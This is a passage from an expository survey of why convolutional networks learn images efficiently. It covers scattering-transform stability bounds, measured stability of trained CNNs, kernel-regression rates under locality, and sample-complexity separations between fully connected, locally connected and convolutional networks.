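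A few rounds are enough in practice. On photographs of objects from Caltech-101, with the widest window Bruna and Mallat tried, the first round captured 73.4% of the squared norm, the second 22.0% and the third 3.6%.

Mallat proves that if the gradient is at most 1/2 everywhere, the output changes by at most

C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) max|τ| + L max|∇τ| + max|Hτ|).

Here m is the number of layers of coefficients, counting the plain average as the first, and Hτ contains the second derivatives of τ, which are small if the deformation varies smoothly. L is a logarithmic factor that becomes a constant for images of bounded size. The proof compares filtering a deformed image with deforming a filtered one. For wavelets, the gradient and second derivatives of τ bound the difference between the two results, and each layer adds at most one such error. The averaging in step 3 limits the effect of the net shift.

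A representation that sends every image to zero would also be stable, so a bound like this is useful only if the representation keeps information. Mallat proves that for suitable wavelets the scattering transform has the same norm as the image. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) gives a similar stability bound without wavelets, and without the second-derivative term, for features that record the largest response of a suitable template over all shifts.

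### Where fixed filters succeed and fail

Bruna and Mallat tested the transform on MNIST digits with two standard classifiers. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to fit a flat, low-dimensional space to each class, and the other is a support vector machine (SVM). The table gives the test error in percent for two rounds of scattering, for a Fourier modulus computed in small windows, and for a CNN with learned filters.

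| Training images | Fourier, PCA | Scattering, PCA | Scattering, SVM | Trained CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.35 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.74 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With 300 training images, scattering with the PCA classifier made about a third fewer errors than the CNN. The CNN had caught up by 10,000 images, as expected if it has to learn from examples something that scattering has built in. With the same PCA classifier, the Fourier modulus led to 1.6 to 2.6 times as many errors as scattering. Part of that difference comes from the second round of filtering, but scattering with a single round also did better than the Fourier modulus, with an error of 5.7% at 300 images.

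Handwritten digits are a favorable case because deformations account for most of the variation within each class. Fixed filters do much worse on ImageNet. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) reported that scattering followed by a small fully connected network placed the correct class among its five best guesses 65.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 contest, and 94.1% for ResNet-152, a much deeper CNN. They attribute the shortfall to clutter and to differences in the structure of the patterns, which no small deformation can undo. Bruna and Mallat had already acknowledged that such variation calls for learned filters.

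A network can, however, reach AlexNet's accuracy without learning its first filters from data. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) describes a network that roughly matches AlexNet by adding a few learned layers to a fixed scattering transform. Zarka and colleagues surpassed AlexNet by learning a classifier and a single dictionary of patterns on top of the scattering coefficients. The further 15 percentage points between AlexNet and ResNet-152 need another explanation.

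### Extending the bound to convolutional kernels

Bietti and Mairal extend the stability bound from wavelets to a kernel whose function space contains a large class of CNNs. Each layer of their representation takes the patch around every point, maps it to a set of nonlinear features, and averages the result over a window of width σ_k. After n layers,

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C_1 (1 + n) max|∇τ| + (C_2/σ_n) max|τ|) ‖x‖,

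provided that the gradient is at most 1/2 and that no patch is wider than a fixed multiple κ of the previous layer's averaging window. Only the last window, σ_n, limits the effect of a shift, because the earlier operations are all equivariant.

The bound is lower for smaller patches. For two-dimensional images, C_1 grows as κ³. Larger patches reach a given final window in fewer layers, but this saves only a factor of log κ, so the total grows as κ³/log κ. Going from κ = 3 to κ = 7 makes the total about seven times as large. This agrees with the common practice of stacking many layers of 3 by 3 filters, although an upper bound cannot prove that larger filters are less stable. In a small experiment with two-layer kernels on deformed digits, Bietti and Mairal found that larger patches could make the representation less stable.

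An individual network f in this function space satisfies

|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖,

where the norm ‖f‖ measures the complexity of the function. A network is therefore guaranteed to be stable only if its norm is small. Bietti and Mairal bound the norm using the size of the weights in each layer, and prove a similar result for networks with the usual max(0, u) nonlinearity. They do not show that ordinary training keeps the weights small enough for the guarantee to mean much.

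Their bound, unlike Mallat's, also gets slowly worse as the image contains finer detail. Results for other convolutional architectures often rely on assumptions about the images instead. For example, the bounds in *Deep convolutional neural networks based on the special affine Fourier transform* (2026) apply only to a prescribed class of signals that change little under small deformations.

### Trained networks learn to be stable

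Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested whether trained networks have this property. They generated random smooth deformations that leave the edges of the image in place and move the content near the center by about one pixel. They then compared the effect of each deformation with that of random noise η that changes the pixel values by the same total amount:

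R_f = median ‖f(x_τ) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Without the comparison to noise, a network that barely responds to anything would count as stable. A value of 1 means the output is as sensitive to deformations as to noise, and smaller values mean it is relatively stable to deformations.

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for all the architectures tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for two modern types of CNN, ResNet and EfficientNet, on four data sets including ImageNet. R_f began to fall once the training set reached about 1,000 images, and on CIFAR-10 it kept falling as the set grew. Training on shifted and cropped copies of the images had only a small effect on the result.

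Convolution alone was not enough to make R_f small. In LeNet, an early CNN with two convolutional layers, R_f fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other data sets. In a fully connected network, R_f rose during training.

These measurements are compatible with the low sensitivity that some theorems guarantee before training. The theorems limit how much a deformation can change the output, and an untrained network can satisfy that limit while responding just as weakly to noise. The bounds therefore don't explain what distinguishes a good trained network from an untrained one.

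Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that the test error was close to 0.2 √R_f, which is about 2% for a network with R_f = 0.01 and about 20% for one with R_f = 1. The table gives the correlation of the logarithm of the test error with the logarithm of R_f and with the logarithm of the sensitivity to deformations alone (relative to how much the output varies between images).

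| Data set | Deformations alone | R_f |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The CIFAR-10 figure is the highest of five, and on SVHN the simpler measure did better. The architectures also differ in depth, size and other features that affect accuracy, so the correlation does not show that stability causes good performance. However, a model of hierarchical data discussed later offers a reason for the link.

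R_f falls partly because networks become more sensitive to noise. More accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to noise, and sensitivity to deformations alone did not always decrease with more training data. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier has to change its output sharply at the boundary between two classes. If irrelevant deformations don't affect its output, it can learn where those changes belong from fewer examples.

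*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) investigated how this stability develops. A filter with nearly equal weights averages over its patch, so a network can learn to pool spatially even without a pooling layer. When VGG11, a CNN, was trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother. A network can also pool across channels by combining those that detect transformed versions of the same pattern, such as an edge at two angles. Tomasini and colleagues tested for this by randomly rewiring the connections between channels while leaving every filter intact. The rewired networks lost some, but not all, of their relative stability, which indicates that training produces both kinds of pooling.

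The learned averaging also helps explain the greater sensitivity to noise. Averaging normally cancels noise, but max(0, u) removes negative values, so the remaining noise is positive and accumulates from layer to layer. Tomasini and colleagues derived this effect for a simple task in which the network judges whether two bright pixels are within a certain distance of each other. Sensitivity to noise increases in proportion to the size of the receptive field, which grows with depth. Sensitivity to deformations falls in inverse proportion to that size if the layers use strides, and to its square if they do not.

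## Locality and the curse of dimensionality

Locality, unlike translation symmetry, can remove the curse of dimensionality, but only if the function to be learned is also local. The clearest results are for kernel regression, where one can calculate how quickly the error falls as the training set grows.

### Functions that are sums over patches

A target function is local if it is a sum of functions that each depend on one small patch:

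f(x) = g_1(x_(1)) + g_2(x_(2)) + … + g_P(x_(P)).

Here x_(i) is the patch of t pixels starting at position i, and P is the number of patches. On a ring with one patch for every starting position, P equals d. If all the g_i are the same function, f is also invariant to shifts. With patches of three pixels, x_1x_2x_3 + x_4x_6 + x_5 is local and x_1x_500 is not. A local function can depend on every pixel, but it has no term that combines distant pixels.

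Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, relate such functions to the "bag of words" view of recognition, in which an image's class depends on which small features it contains but not on where they are. A classifier can then add up the evidence from each patch.

Local functions are a tiny fraction of all functions. Misiakiewicz and Mei compare the two for images whose pixels are all either 1 or −1. The functions of d such pixels form a space with 2^d dimensions, while the local functions with patches of s pixels form a space with only d × 2^(s−1) + 1 dimensions, which is exponential in the patch size rather than the image size. For d = 1,024 and s = 9, locality reduces the dimension from 2^1,024 to 262,145.

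### Building a kernel from patches

Let C(u, v) be a kernel that compares two patches of s pixels. Averaging it over positions gives the kernel of a locally connected network (LCN) with one hidden layer:

K_LCN(x, x′) = (1/P) Σ_i C(x_(i), x′_(i)).

With weight sharing and global average pooling, the average runs over all pairs of positions:

K_CNN(x, x′) = (1/P²) Σ_i Σ_j C(x_(i), x′_(j)).

In both cases C is the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network (FCN) that takes s pixels as its input.

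Kernel regression learns the eigenfunctions of a kernel K in order of eigenvalue, largest first. A function φ is an eigenfunction of K with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all images x′ gives λφ(x).

The eigenfunctions of K_LCN depend on single patches, which is easy to check when the patches do not overlap and vary independently. If φ is a zero-mean eigenfunction of the patch kernel C with eigenvalue λ, then φ(x_(i)) is an eigenfunction of K_LCN with eigenvalue λ/P. This is because, when K_LCN is applied to φ(x_(i)), every term that compares patches at a position other than i has the average of φ as a factor and is therefore zero, which leaves only λφ(x_(i))/P. By the same argument, the sum of φ over all patches is an eigenfunction of K_CNN, also with eigenvalue λ/P. The LCN kernel therefore has P eigenfunctions, one for each position, for every eigenfunction of the CNN kernel.

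Overlapping patches lead to a similar result. For images of 1s and −1s, Misiakiewicz and Mei show that the eigenfunctions of the LCN kernel are products of pixels that fit inside one patch. Among products with the same number of pixels, the eigenvalue is proportional to the number of patches that contain all the product's pixels. With nine-pixel patches, two adjacent pixels share eight patches, while pixels eight places apart share only one. The kernel therefore learns short-range products more easily. If no patch contains all of a product's pixels, the eigenvalue is zero and the kernel cannot learn that product from any amount of data.

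### The filter size sets the exponent

Favero and colleagues use these kernels in a teacher-student model, in which a known function (the teacher) generates the labels and the student is trained to recover it. The teacher is a random local function with patches of t pixels. The student is kernel regression without a ridge penalty, using a CNN or LCN kernel with filters of s pixels. The exponent α_t describes the teacher's smoothness. If α_t > 2m, the functions g_i have at least m derivatives. A similar exponent, α_s, describes the smoothness that the student's kernel assumes.

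The error then falls as n^(−β). If each pixel value is uniformly distributed on a circle, the eigenfunctions are waves and the exponent β follows in three steps.

1. A wave over a patch has s frequencies, one per pixel. Let k be their overall size. The number of waves with size below k grows as k^s.
2. The student learns about n waves from n examples, starting with the lowest frequencies. It therefore learns the waves up to k of about n^(1/s).
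3. The remaining error is the part of the target above this cutoff. For a teacher with smoothness α_t, that part shrinks as k^(−α_t).

Putting these together gives an error of n^(−α_t/s), so

β = α_t/s.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels in the image. It holds if the student's filter size s is at least the teacher's patch size t, and if the target is not too much smoother than the student assumes (α_t ≤ 2(α_s + s)). If s is smaller than t, the student cannot represent the target, and its error levels off.

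The table shows what this means for a smoothness exponent of 2. (The theorem excludes even integers, so 2 stands for a value close to it.)

| Filter | Pixels, s | β = 2/s | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 0.22 | 2^4.5, about 23 times |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 0.08 | 2^12.5, about 5,800 times |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 0.04 | 2^24.5, about 24 million times |
| Whole image, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 2^512 times |

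The number of examples needed still grows exponentially, but with filter size instead of image size. Locality therefore helps only if the filters are small.

Translation invariance has a much weaker effect than locality. An LCN student has P waves for every one that a CNN student has, so its error with n examples equals the CNN's error with n/P examples. The LCN's error is (n/P)^(−α_t/s), which has the same exponent as the CNN's. With P = 1,024 positions, nine-pixel filters and α_t = 2, the LCN's error is 1,024^(2/9), or about 4.7, times the CNN's at every training set size. The LCN needs 1,024 times as many examples to reach the same error, because it has to learn the same patch function separately at each position.

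The second step of the derivation relies on the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics, and is proven only in special cases, such as inputs on a regular grid. Favero and colleagues tested the prediction in simulations with 128 to 8,192 examples and found the expected exponents for different image sizes. The exponents also held for inputs on a sphere and for the actual tangent kernels of small CNNs, neither of which the theorem covers. When they divided the LCN student's sample sizes by the number of patches, its learning curves coincided with those of the CNN student.

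Misiakiewicz and Mei prove a similar result for the related case of ridge regression with a well-chosen ridge. The error of the LCN kernel is at most a constant times a power of d/n, and the power depends only on the patch kernel. In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Favero's 2025 thesis still gives an exponent that depends on the filter size and not on the image size.

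### What pooling adds

Misiakiewicz and Mei also compare how many examples different kernels need to learn a shift-invariant polynomial of degree ℓ whose terms each fit inside one patch. The table gives their formulas and the resulting values for d = 1,024, s = 9 and a pooling window of ω = 4. The formulas leave out constants and apply when both s and d are large, so only the ratios between the values are informative.

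| Kernel | Examples needed | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 1,048,576 | about 1.07 billion |
| Full-width filters, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Local filters, no pooling | d s^(ℓ−1) | 9,216 | 82,944 |
| Local filters, local pooling | d s^(ℓ−1)/ω | 2,304 | 20,736 |
| Local filters, global pooling | s^(ℓ−1) | 9 | 81 |

Without pooling, an LCN and a CNN have the same kernel in the infinite-width limit, so the third row covers both. Weight sharing changes the kernel in this limit only when the network also has pooling.

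The invariance from global pooling again saves a factor of d, here 1,024, whatever the degree. Locality saves a factor of (d/s)^(ℓ−1) for targets of degree ℓ, which is about 114 for degree 2 and about 12,900 for degree 3. Locality therefore saves more than invariance only for more complicated targets, those of degree 3 or higher.

Pooling over a window smaller than the image changes which local functions the kernel learns first, but usually does not exclude any. For example, the sum of all products x_i x_{i+1} x_{i+2} is shift-invariant, while a second sum, in which the signs of these products alternate along the ring, changes sign when the image shifts by one pixel. A pooling window of 5 multiplies the eigenvalue of the first sum by 5 and that of the second by 1/5. In a simulation with 30 pixels, the kernel with local pooling did worse on the alternating sum, as expected, and the kernels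 with global pooling could not fit it.

Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, also describes this effect: the function g_i that the kernel applies to a patch may depend on the position i, but pooling penalizes rapid changes in g_i from one position to the next. A wider pooling window makes the penalty stronger.

### Image labels are not sums over patches

A sum over patches cannot represent many simple rules, such as one that puts an image in a class if it contains a cat or a dog but not both. If the patches of a cat alone and of a dog alone each raise the score above the threshold, an image with both animals scores higher still, so the sum wrongly includes it. Rearranging the patches also doesn't change a shift-invariant sum over non-overlapping patches, so such a sum cannot distinguish a face from a scrambled one.

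Bietti measured how much interactions between patches affect accuracy on CIFAR-10, using kernels with two convolutional layers and 3 by 3 patches. With a linear second layer, the kernel was essentially a sum over patches, and it classified 80.9% of the test images correctly. A quadratic second layer, which adds interactions between pairs of patches, raised this to 86.9%. A cubic one reached 87.7%, and the exponential kernel Bietti used as a reference reached 87.9%.

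Sums over small patches classify CIFAR-10 images surprisingly well, and adding pairs of patches provides most of the remaining gain in accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a favorable case, however, because its images are only 32 pixels wide and rough color and texture are often enough to identify the class.

The quadratic kernel represents functions of the form Σ g_ij(x_(i), x_(j)), but only for some pairs of patches. The second layer's filter determines the possible distances between the two patches, and pooling in the first layer allows some variation around those distances. Combining patches that are farther apart requires larger filters, more pooling or more layers.

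### Deep kernels adapt to the scale of the target

In *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022) analyze kernels of any depth. Their networks have non-overlapping filters and no pooling, so the receptive fields form a tree that ends in a single unit covering the whole image.

The eigenfunctions of the deep kernel fall into groups, one for each layer, and those in a group depend only on one receptive field of that layer. Let D_l be the number of independent directions in which the pixels of such a field can vary. Cagnetta and colleagues fix the length of each first-layer patch, so a two-pixel patch has one such direction (an angle), and a field of eight pixels has four. For a wave of frequency k, the eigenvalue of the tangent kernel falls as

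k^(−(1 + D_l)).

Waves on small receptive fields have much larger eigenvalues than waves of the same frequency k on large ones, so the convolutional kernel learns them first. In a fully connected kernel, the eigenvalue falls as k^(−(1 + D)), where D is the number of directions for the whole image, even if the wave depends on a single patch.

Now suppose that the target is a sum of functions on receptive fields of layer l and has m well-behaved derivatives. Without a ridge, Cagnetta and colleagues predict the exponent

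β = 2m/(1 + D_l) × (1 + D)/D.

For an image with 1,024 pixels and first-layer patches of two pixels, D is 512. With m = 1, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data if the receptive fields have 8 pixels, about 90,000 times as much if they have 64, and 2^256 times if the target depends on the whole image. These predictions rely on the same heuristic as before. For ridge regression, Cagnetta and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee, which gives a factor of about 11 for the 8-pixel fields.

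Deep kernels improve on one-layer kernels because they don't require matching the filter size to the target in advance. A deep kernel can represent any function of the image, yet it learns local functions at a rate that depends on the scale of those functions. In simulations, a student of depth four efficiently learned teachers of depth two and three, but not a teacher of depth four, which depended on the whole input.

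The curse of dimensionality returns when the target depends on pixels that are far apart. The smallest receptive field containing all of those pixels determines how hard the target is to learn, so a target that combines two patches at opposite ends of the image is as hard to learn as one that also depends on everything between them.

Even a target with the same hierarchical structure as the student can require an impractical amount of data to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues take the output of an infinitely wide, deep CNN with random weights as the target. This output is a Gaussian process, a random function whose kernel is known, and the best way to learn it is kernel regression with that same kernel. The error then falls as a power of the number of training examples, with exponent 3/D, and no method can do better. With D = 512, halving the error takes about 2^171 times as much data. They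 conclude that these functions are not good models of real data, which networks do learn efficiently.

Hierarchical wiring does not make a function easy to learn, because the units in a very wide network can pass on too many features. A stricter assumption is that the target has the form g(h_1(x_1), h_2(x_2)), where h_1 and h_2 each reduce their part of the image to a single number. Idealized learners can learn such functions from few examples, but preliminary tests by Cagnetta and colleagues suggested that deep CNNs in the kernel regime cannot. Later sections discuss whether trained networks can, which is a question about feature learning.

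### Distance and degree

So far, the number of examples needed to learn a target has depended on how many pixels it combines and how far apart they are. Xiao (2022), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, shows that it also depends on the degree of the interaction. With a fixed number of examples, a network can learn interactions of higher degree only if the pixels are closer together.

Xiao assigns each eigenfunction a learning index, which is the sum of two parts. He proves that when d is very large and there are d^r training examples, the kernel learns the eigenfunctions with an index below r and none with an index above r.

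The frequency index measures a function's degree. If each patch has d^a pixels, each degree adds a to the index. For a fully connected network, the patch is the whole image, so a = 1 and learning a function of degree h takes more than d^h examples, as before.

The spatial index measures distance along the connections of the network. It is a sum over the smallest tree of connections that joins all the patches involved to the output, where each connection into a unit with d^b inputs adds b. Patches that share a unit in an early layer need fewer connections than patches whose paths meet only near the output.

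The table applies this, with d^2.8 examples, to a polynomial of degree h that combines two patches. The second and third networks have patches of d^0.5 pixels, and the third adds two convolutional layers with filters of size d^0.25. The last network has patches of d^0.1 pixels and nine further layers with filters of size d^0.1.

| Network | Index, nearby patches | Index, distant patches | Highest degree, nearby | Highest degree, distant |
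|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | h | h | 2 | 2 |
| One convolutional layer | 1 + h/2 | 1 + h/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two further layers | 0.75 + h/2 | 1 + h/2 | 4 | 3 |
| Nine further layers, small filters | 1 + h/10 | 1.8 + h/10 | 17 | 9 |

Small filters make high-degree interactions easier to learn, and depth does the same for short-range ones. Interactions that are both long-range and high-degree remain the hardest to learn for every deep network in the table. Xiao sees these effects as one reason for the success of architectures that combine small filters, many layers and high-resolution images.

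These results apply in the limit of large d, and the numbers are not realistic. For d = 1,024, a budget of d^2.8 is about 268 million examples, and a patch of d^0.1 pixels has only two. The theory is more useful for ranking functions by difficulty. Xiao tested the ranking with 256 inputs and patches of size 4, and found good agreement for kernels and for networks of ordinary width trained by gradient descent. Xiao also found that global pooling reduces the number of examples needed but does not shorten training when data are unlimited.

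### Real images and learned features

All these calculations assume that the pixels or patches are uniformly distributed, and most of the proofs also assume that they are independent. In photographs, neighboring patches are strongly correlated, and the pixels within a patch vary much more in some directions than in others. Misiakiewicz and Mei point out that whitening the patches, which evens out this variation, greatly improves the accuracy of convolutional kernels. The shape of the distribution therefore matters, but the theory does not yet account for it.

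Favero and colleagues tested local kernels on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, but their account of the result is inconsistent. In the main text, they report that the error falls faster with smaller filters, as the theory predicts, while in the appendix they describe the exponent as increasing with the filter size. They present the result as evidence for locality in both places, so the appendix may contain a slip. Until someone clarifies this, the experiment gives only weak support for applying the formula to photographs.

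The simplified architectures are also less accurate. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed pooling and the overlap between filters from LeNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 53%. This nine-point drop is larger than the gain Bietti found from adding interactions between patches, though Cagnetta and colleagues consider the two accuracies reasonably close.

Because a kernel's features are fixed, the exponent α_t/s contains the student's filter size instead of the teacher's. If only 4 of the 9 pixels in each patch matter, a kernel with nine-pixel filters still has to fit the target using waves over all 9. A network that learns its filters could reduce the weights on the other 5 pixels. Cagnetta and colleagues cite several proofs that networks that learn features need fewer examples than networks in the kernel regime when the target depends on only a few of the inputs.

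## Separating the effects of locality and weight sharing

In kernel regression, small filters change how fast the error falls as training examples are added, while weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a fixed factor. These results may not carry over to networks that learn their features. A wide enough fully connected network (FCN) can compute anything a locally connected network (LCN) or convolutional network (CNN) can, so a proof that the FCN needs more examples must use some property of how it is trained. Most of these proofs use a symmetry of gradient descent.

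### Why gradient descent treats rotated data alike

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives the argument that the later proofs build on. It concerns rotations of the space of all images. Such a rotation U mixes the values of all d pixels while preserving lengths and angles. This is different from turning the picture, and a rotated photograph would usually look like noise. The argument has five steps.

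1. A unit in the first layer of an FCN depends on the image x only through the product w·x with its weights w. Rotating both leaves the product unchanged: (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x.
2. Gradient descent changes w by adding multiples of the training images. If someone rotates the training images and the starting weights, every update rotates with them, and the later layers receive the same values as before.
3. After any number of steps, the network trained on rotated images therefore makes the same prediction for Ux as the original network makes for x.
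4. Independent Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation. The FCN thus performs equally well on the original and the rotated data, on average over the random start, even if nobody rotates its starting weights.
5. An FCN that learns a task from n examples can therefore learn every rotated version of that task from n examples.

The last step requires many examples because a task can have a huge number of rotated versions. Li and colleagues take images of d independent Gaussian pixels and ask whether the first half of the pixels has a larger sum of squares than the second. Rotating such images does not change their distribution, so only the labeling rule changes. The rotated rules include a family with (d/2)(d/2 − 1)/2 adjustable parameters, which is 130,816 for d = 1,024. Each yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so reaching a small enough fixed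 error takes on the order of d² examples. A two-layer CNN needs only a constant number of examples because it can pool each half of the image into a single number and then only has to learn how to weigh the two.

A regression version of the theorem has no hidden constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squared pixels, with unknown weights. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of the target's mean square, an FCN trained in this way needs at least

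(1 − ε) d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, while d examples are enough for a suitable CNN. With d = 1,024 and ε = 0.5, that is 262,911 examples against 1,024.

Li and colleagues also tried a similar task on real photographs, which the theorem does not cover. They labeled CIFAR-10 images by whether the red channel was stronger than the green one. CNNs with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat FCNs with thousands of hidden units. This tests whether the CNNs' advantage depends on Gaussian pixels, but not whether object recognition poses the same difficulty, because the labels still came from an artificial rule.

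### Which training methods escape the bound

The bound of order d² applies only to training methods with the rotation symmetry. These include stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from Gaussian starting weights, with or without momentum or a penalty on the squared weights. The optimizers Adam and AdaGrad lack this symmetry because they adjust the step size separately for each weight, and so treat the original pixel axes differently from other directions. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights also breaks the symmetry, as does a starting distribution that is not the same in all directions.

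These alternatives usually keep a smaller symmetry. If the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, an FCN trained with Adam does equally well after the pixels of all images are scrambled in the same way. Li and colleagues show that this symmetry alone can require on the order of d examples. In their task, a ring of d pixels is black except for two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. Any learner unaffected by scrambling needs at least d/10 examples to get its expected error down to 25%, or 103 examples for d = 1,024. A CNN that fits nine training examples learns the rule perfectly with 99% probability.

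The Gaussian task is hard for every training method with the symmetry, because its input distribution is the same after any rotation. A 2004 technique by Andrew Ng, which inspired this work, could not rule out that each variant of SGD has its own hard task, which some other variant could learn easily. The theorem covers the usual way of training FCNs. It does not apply to an FCN that starts from asymmetric weights, such as those of a trained CNN, so a better way of training FCNs may exist.

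### Which symmetry each property removes

Wang and Wu separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing by adding LCNs to the comparison. Their target function is the product of two sums, one for each half of the image. Each half is split into neighboring pairs of pixels, and each pair contributes the square of its first pixel minus the square of its second. The pixels are again independent Gaussians, and the local networks use filters of size 2 with a stride of 2, so each first-layer unit takes one pair as input. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on label noise and accuracy.

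| Network | Changes to the images that do not affect how well it learns | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | any rotation | at least d² |
| LCN | swapping the pixels of any pair | at least d, at most d log⁴ d |
| CNN | no independent swaps | at most about log² d |

An LCN has separate weights for each pair, and the two weights applied to a pair start out with the same distribution. Swapping the pair's two pixels in every image therefore doesn't affect how well the network learns. Each swap reverses the sign of one term in the target, so the LCN must learn the correct order separately for each of the d/2 pairs. A CNN applies the same filter to every pair, so learning the correct order for one pair gives it the correct order for all of them.

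Locality removes the rotations that mix pixels from different patches, and weight sharing removes the changes that affect one patch independently of the others. On this task, each property reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about d, ignoring logarithms. The lower bound for LCNs also holds for Adam, while the one for FCNs holds only for SGD. The upper bounds are weaker evidence about practice because they apply to an idealized learner that finds the global minimum of the training error plus a penalty, and Wang and Wu do not prove that SGD finds this minimum.

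The same paper shows that a deep CNN with small filters can also learn targets that are not local. Suppose the target depends on only k of the d pixels, which can be anywhere in the image. A filter with weights (1, 0) keeps the left pixel of every pair, and one with weights (0, 1) keeps the right pixel. Each layer halves the number of remaining pixels, so for d = 1,024, ten layers of such filters can select any single pixel. With k channels the network can select all k pixels, whereas kernels cannot adapt their filters in this way. Weight sharing keeps the number of weights per layer independent of d, so about log² d examples suffice if the function of the selected pixels is simple enough.

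This guarantee is again for the idealized learner, but Wang and Wu also trained networks in the ordinary way, with Adam and no penalty. With 4,096 input pixels and 400 examples, a six-layer CNN learned sparse targets whether the relevant pixels were close together or far apart. A small two-layer FCN fitted the same training data but failed on new examples.

### A pattern hidden in one noisy patch

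In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to these results. First, the results compare an idealized CNN with an FCN trained by SGD, so the training method differs as well as the architecture. Second, the tasks are little like vision, where an object can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background.

Their own task is closer to that situation. An image consists of P patches of s pixels each. A fixed but unknown pattern appears in one randomly chosen patch, either unchanged or with its sign reversed, and the network has to predict which. Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every pixel.

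Among n examples, the pattern appears in any given patch only about n/P times. An FCN can't transfer what it learns about the pattern in one patch to another, and its architecture doesn't specify which pixels form a patch. It therefore has to find a direction among all Ps pixels for each patch separately, which takes on the order of σ²Ps examples per patch, or σ²P²s in total. The patches are built into an LCN's architecture, so it only has to find a direction among s pixels, but it still has to do this separately for every patch. It needs at least σ²Ps examples. (The paper's short statement of the LCN theorem gives the FCN figure, but its proof and the rest of the text give σ²Ps.) A CNN uses all the examples to learn one filter.

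The next table applies the formulas to images of 1,024 pixels with σ² = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Network | Examples needed | 64 patches of 16 pixels | 16 patches of 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | at least P²s | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| LCN | at least Ps | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| LCN | at most P(P + s) | 5,120 | 1,280 |
| CNN | at most P + s | 80 | 80 |

Locality and weight sharing each give a guaranteed saving of a factor of Ps/(P + s), which is 12.8 in both columns. The true saving from locality may be larger, since the two bounds for LCNs do not match.

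Lahoti and colleagues answer their first objection by proving the upper bounds for a form of gradient descent that respects the symmetries of the LCN and the CNN. Two steps are enough. The first slightly aligns the filters with the pattern. The network's nonlinearity sets small responses to zero, so in the second step most of the noise patches drop out and the filters can align closely with the pattern. Learning s unknown numbers should ideally take about s examples instead of P + s. They attribute the extra P to their analysis of gradient descent, and suggest that an efficient algorithm may need these extra examples.

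The task is still much simpler than recognizing a cat. Each image contains one pattern, which always fills exactly one patch and varies only in its sign and the noise. A network with one hidden layer can solve the task, so the result does not explain why depth helps.

### What small filters make possible and what they rule out

Locality can also determine whether gradient descent makes any progress. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, consider inputs of d bits, each 1 or −1, with a label that depends on k consecutive bits. The position of these bits is unknown but the same in every input.

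A CNN with filters of size k can learn this even if its filters barely move from their random starting values. In the proof's construction, each filter responds to exactly one of the 2^k possible patterns. With enough filters, every pattern has a detector, and the output layer, which has separate weights for each position, can learn which detections matter. The numbers of filters, examples and training steps needed grow polynomially with d as long as k is at most of order log d. For example, when d = 1,024 and k = 10, there are 1,024 patterns to detect.

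A label equal to the product of the k bits is difficult for an FCN to learn. The starting weights contain no information about the order of the bits, so the product of 10 neighboring bits is as hard to learn as the product of any other 10. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 1,024, and all these products are uncorrelated. A hidden unit whose output lies between −1 and 1 therefore typically has a correlation of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹² with the correct product. The gradient on the unit's output weight is the same size, so training hardly gets started.

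This result shows that the gradient is too small for a computer with limited precision to follow. As Lahoti and colleagues point out, it is not a lower bound on the number of examples. The difference may not matter much for practical training, but the result is not directly comparable to the others.

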